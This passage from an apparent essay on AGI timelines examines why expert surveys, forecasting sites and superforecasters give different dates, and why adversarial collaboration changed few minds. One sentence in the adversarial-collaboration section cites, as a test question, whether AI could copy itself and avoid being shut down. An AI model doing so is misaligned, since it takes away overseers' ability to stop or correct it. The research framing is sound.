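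The recent errors still suggest correcting the panel's dates. If the experts' expected waits are twice as long as they should be, the conditional quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 become roughly 2033, 2038 and 2046. If the chance of AGI this century stays at 80%, the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 rises from 22% to about 45%. The chance that it arrives between 2041 and 2059 stays at about 30%, because the probability that moves into those years from later ones roughly offsets the probability that moves out to earlier ones.

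Halving every wait may overcorrect. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Their worst errors were about mathematics, benchmarks and AI companies' revenue. Progress on those measures is well ahead of AI's ability to do a whole job, which the panel's definition of AGI requires.

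## Why informed people give different dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The LEAP panel's median year for a similar system is around 2057. Both groups follow AI closely. Some gaps like this arise because people answer different questions, but others remain when people answer the same question after months of argument.

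### Every task or every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It is usually called the AI Impacts survey, after the research group that several of its authors belong to.

About 1,700 researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". About 800 estimated when it would be possible to build machines that carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

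| Combined forecast | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

These answers are hard to reconcile, because jobs consist of tasks. If machines could do all of a hotel cleaner's tasks better and more cheaply than the cleaner, they could presumably do the cleaner's job, so the date for jobs should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Yet the date for jobs was more than 60 years later in all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

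Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions were explicitly limited to what was feasible. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues wrongly states that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. It also gives the task question a definition from an older survey. Language models drafted most of the review's text and its researchers checked it, but anyone could easily make these mistakes when so many similar definitions are in use.

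Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this probably explains little of the gap. Suppose researchers gave machines an 80% chance of mastering every task by 2116 if nothing disrupted science. For their overall estimate to fall to 50%, they would have to expect a 37.5% chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent it.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before answering the job question, people estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date.

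The method of combining answers could also contribute to the gap. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probability curves and treated "never" as 100 million years. If 30% of people thought a job would never be automatable, the others' average probability would have to reach 71% before the combined forecast reached 50%. All these explanations are conjecture, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

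The 2116 date is a poor guide to general work bots, which only have to do most jobs. The 2047 date is for something harder than a general work bot, and it includes physical tasks. Taken alone, the 2047 date would imply that general work bots are more likely than not to be feasible before 2050, with or without a second wave.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues also tested two ways of asking for a date. They asked a random half of the researchers how many years it would take for the chance that machines would master every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half what that chance would be within three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while the second put it 34 years away, in 2057.

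This is the best evidence that wording alone can change a forecast, because the survey assigned the versions at random. The two dates fall at opposite ends of the period in which a second wave would have to happen. The format may have this effect because being asked about a period of 40 years makes a distant date seem more reasonable, but the survey can't confirm that.

Answers to a less direct question implied a date near the earlier one. The researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If a researcher thought it had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. The median of these projections was 19 years, or about 2042.

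### Comparing surveys over time

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The typical answer gave a 50% chance of this by a year between 2040 and 2050. By 2023 researchers expected a much harder achievement at about the same time. Grace and colleagues' task question, which produced the 2047 date, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

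Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old predictions which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, though they note that it used limited data. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The predicted date hardly changed between the first two surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the period that included ChatGPT's launch, so researchers were responding to events, though perhaps too slowly.

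Forecasting websites need questions that someone can eventually settle. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. Sarma and colleagues think the need for a clear test generally makes such dates earlier. That seems likely, since a list of concrete tests will usually leave out some of what an employee does.

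### What people compare AI with

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still give different dates because they compare AI's progress to different things. Someone who extends the trend in METR's time horizons expects AI to complete software tasks that take a person a working year by 2029 to 2031. Someone who compares AI to electricity expects it to take decades to rebuild workplaces around it. If AGI requires a scientific revolution, its date depends on when someone makes the necessary discovery, and Scott Alexander's rule gives a 39% chance that nobody will have replaced the transformer by the end of 2040.

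A literature review from 2023, which Grace and colleagues cite, shows how far apart such comparisons can be. It collected formal models that each estimate a date in a different way:

| Basis of the estimate | Median year |
|---|---|
| Computing power compared with brains and evolution | 2052 |
| Progress towards brain emulation | 2064 |
| General assumptions about how long research goals take | After 2100 |
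| The pace at which researchers gain new insights | After 3000 |

Some of these models forecast AGI and others forecast AI that transforms the economy, so the choice of comparison does not explain the whole range. The model based on insights is closest to the second-wave view, and its date shows that a forecast that depends on new ideas does not naturally fall in the 2050s. Judgement-based forecasts were mostly earlier than those from the models, with medians between 2039 and 2060.

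Sarma and colleagues sort the real disagreements into three questions: whether present methods are enough, how quickly AI would spread through the economy, and how quickly it would improve after reaching human level. They connect dates in the 2050s or later with the belief that deep learning has fundamental limits and needs replacing. People who think deep learning needs only a few improvements tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s.

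This is a useful map of the arguments, and it puts the second-wave view at the sceptical end of a larger group that expects new ideas will be needed. But Sarma and colleagues built it by reading what forecasters had written, and did not measure how much of the gap in dates each question explains.

People also disagree about which evidence counts. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work than colleagues without it on tasks that suited the model, but did worse on a task that didn't suit it. An optimist can point to the gains and expect better models to handle the other kind of task too, while a sceptic can reply that real jobs contain both kinds.

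Economic figures are no easier to interpret. Researchers in Denmark found that AI had hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. One would expect this if AI mattered little, but also in the early years of a technology whose benefits arrive as slowly as electricity's did.

### Starting from different odds

People who interpret the evidence in the same way can still disagree widely. Suppose a sceptic gives present methods a 10% chance of reaching AGI before 2040 and an optimist gives them 50%. Both then see a result that they consider four times as likely if present methods will succeed by then as if they will not. Under Bayes' rule, the sceptic's estimate rises to 31% and the optimist's to 80%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap has grown from 40 percentage points to 49.

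A second, independent result of the same strength would move them to 64% and 94%, so enough shared evidence brings their estimates closer. But this happens only if they agree on what each result means, and they often disagree. Gary Marcus compared the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Deep Blue's victory at chess, and someone who accepts that comparison has little reason to change their date.

Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Members of the AI Futures Project, for example, share a model and most of their evidence, but in August the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were 90% confident that an automated coder would exist were 40 years apart.

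### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find out why such disagreements last. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, not when AGI would arrive, so the results bear only indirectly on timelines.

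The institute used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
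|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Neither side changed its estimates much. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

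The two groups also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. They and the organisers came up with about 250 questions and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Learning about AI's effects on the economy in the next few years, or its progress in many abilities, would narrow the gap even less.

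We may still learn more about timelines than about catastrophic risk in the next few years. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 also depends on the goals AI systems have and how governments respond, and neither group expected to learn much about all of that by 2030. What present methods achieve should bear more directly on whether they will reach AGI before 2040.

The long-term answers are more relevant to general work bots. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But their dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long list of tasks would still require people. Someone with that view could expect AGI fairly soon but general work bots much later.

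Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This explanation fits what the participants wrote, but nobody tested whether changing a person's starting assumption would change their forecast.

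The institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them is probably a poor guide to how far apart informed people usually are. Other attempts to resolve disagreements have had mixed results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, also changed few minds in the larger 2022 tournament. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had used adversarial collaboration, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

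### Who makes the forecasts

People at AI companies see new models before anyone else, and they benefit when investors expect AGI soon. This incentive doesn't make them wrong, and in Benjamin Todd's comparison, company leaders' recent forecasts missed by less than superforecasters' did.

The companies' enormous spending is less independent as evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies that invest most also tend to predict the earliest dates, and that a company may spend heavily just because it fears falling behind. Employees can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but forecasts based on employees' estimates of their own speed could still contain the same kind of error.

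Academics and founders of rival companies have interests of their own. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton are building alternatives to language models, and it would be awkward for them if language models turned out to be enough. Nobody seems to have tested how much such interests affect anyone's dates. People may also start these companies because they already believe that present methods will fail.

The AI Impacts survey gives little support to the idea that people's careers explain their different dates. Grace and colleagues found that most of the personal details they checked had no significant link to people's answers, and neither citation count nor time in the field made a significant difference to the dates. However, researchers in industry were less likely to respond than those in academia, and few respondents can have worked at the leading AI companies, so the survey can't rule out an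 effect there.

Forecasts did differ by where researchers took their first degree. Those who took it in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so access to technical evidence is unlikely to explain the difference, and the survey does not identify the cause.

Only 7.6% of the researchers said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. Their knowledge of AI also did not let them predict which tasks it would master first. They expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematics problem, but OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem only three years later.

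Superforecasters have shown that they can predict world events, but mostly over short periods. In one large forecasting project, a typical question stayed open for 214 days. Their record on AI is worse. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The superforecasters may have been misled by their habit of assuming that things change slowly, which works well for most questions about the next year.

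People also take their dates partly from one another. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons, though they haven't separated that from a wish to fit in. Abram Demski's median date for superintelligence moves by decades depending on whom he has just talked to. If many forecasters are like him, ten people in the same circle who agree on a date, whether 2030 or 2055, provide much less evidence than ten who reached it separately.
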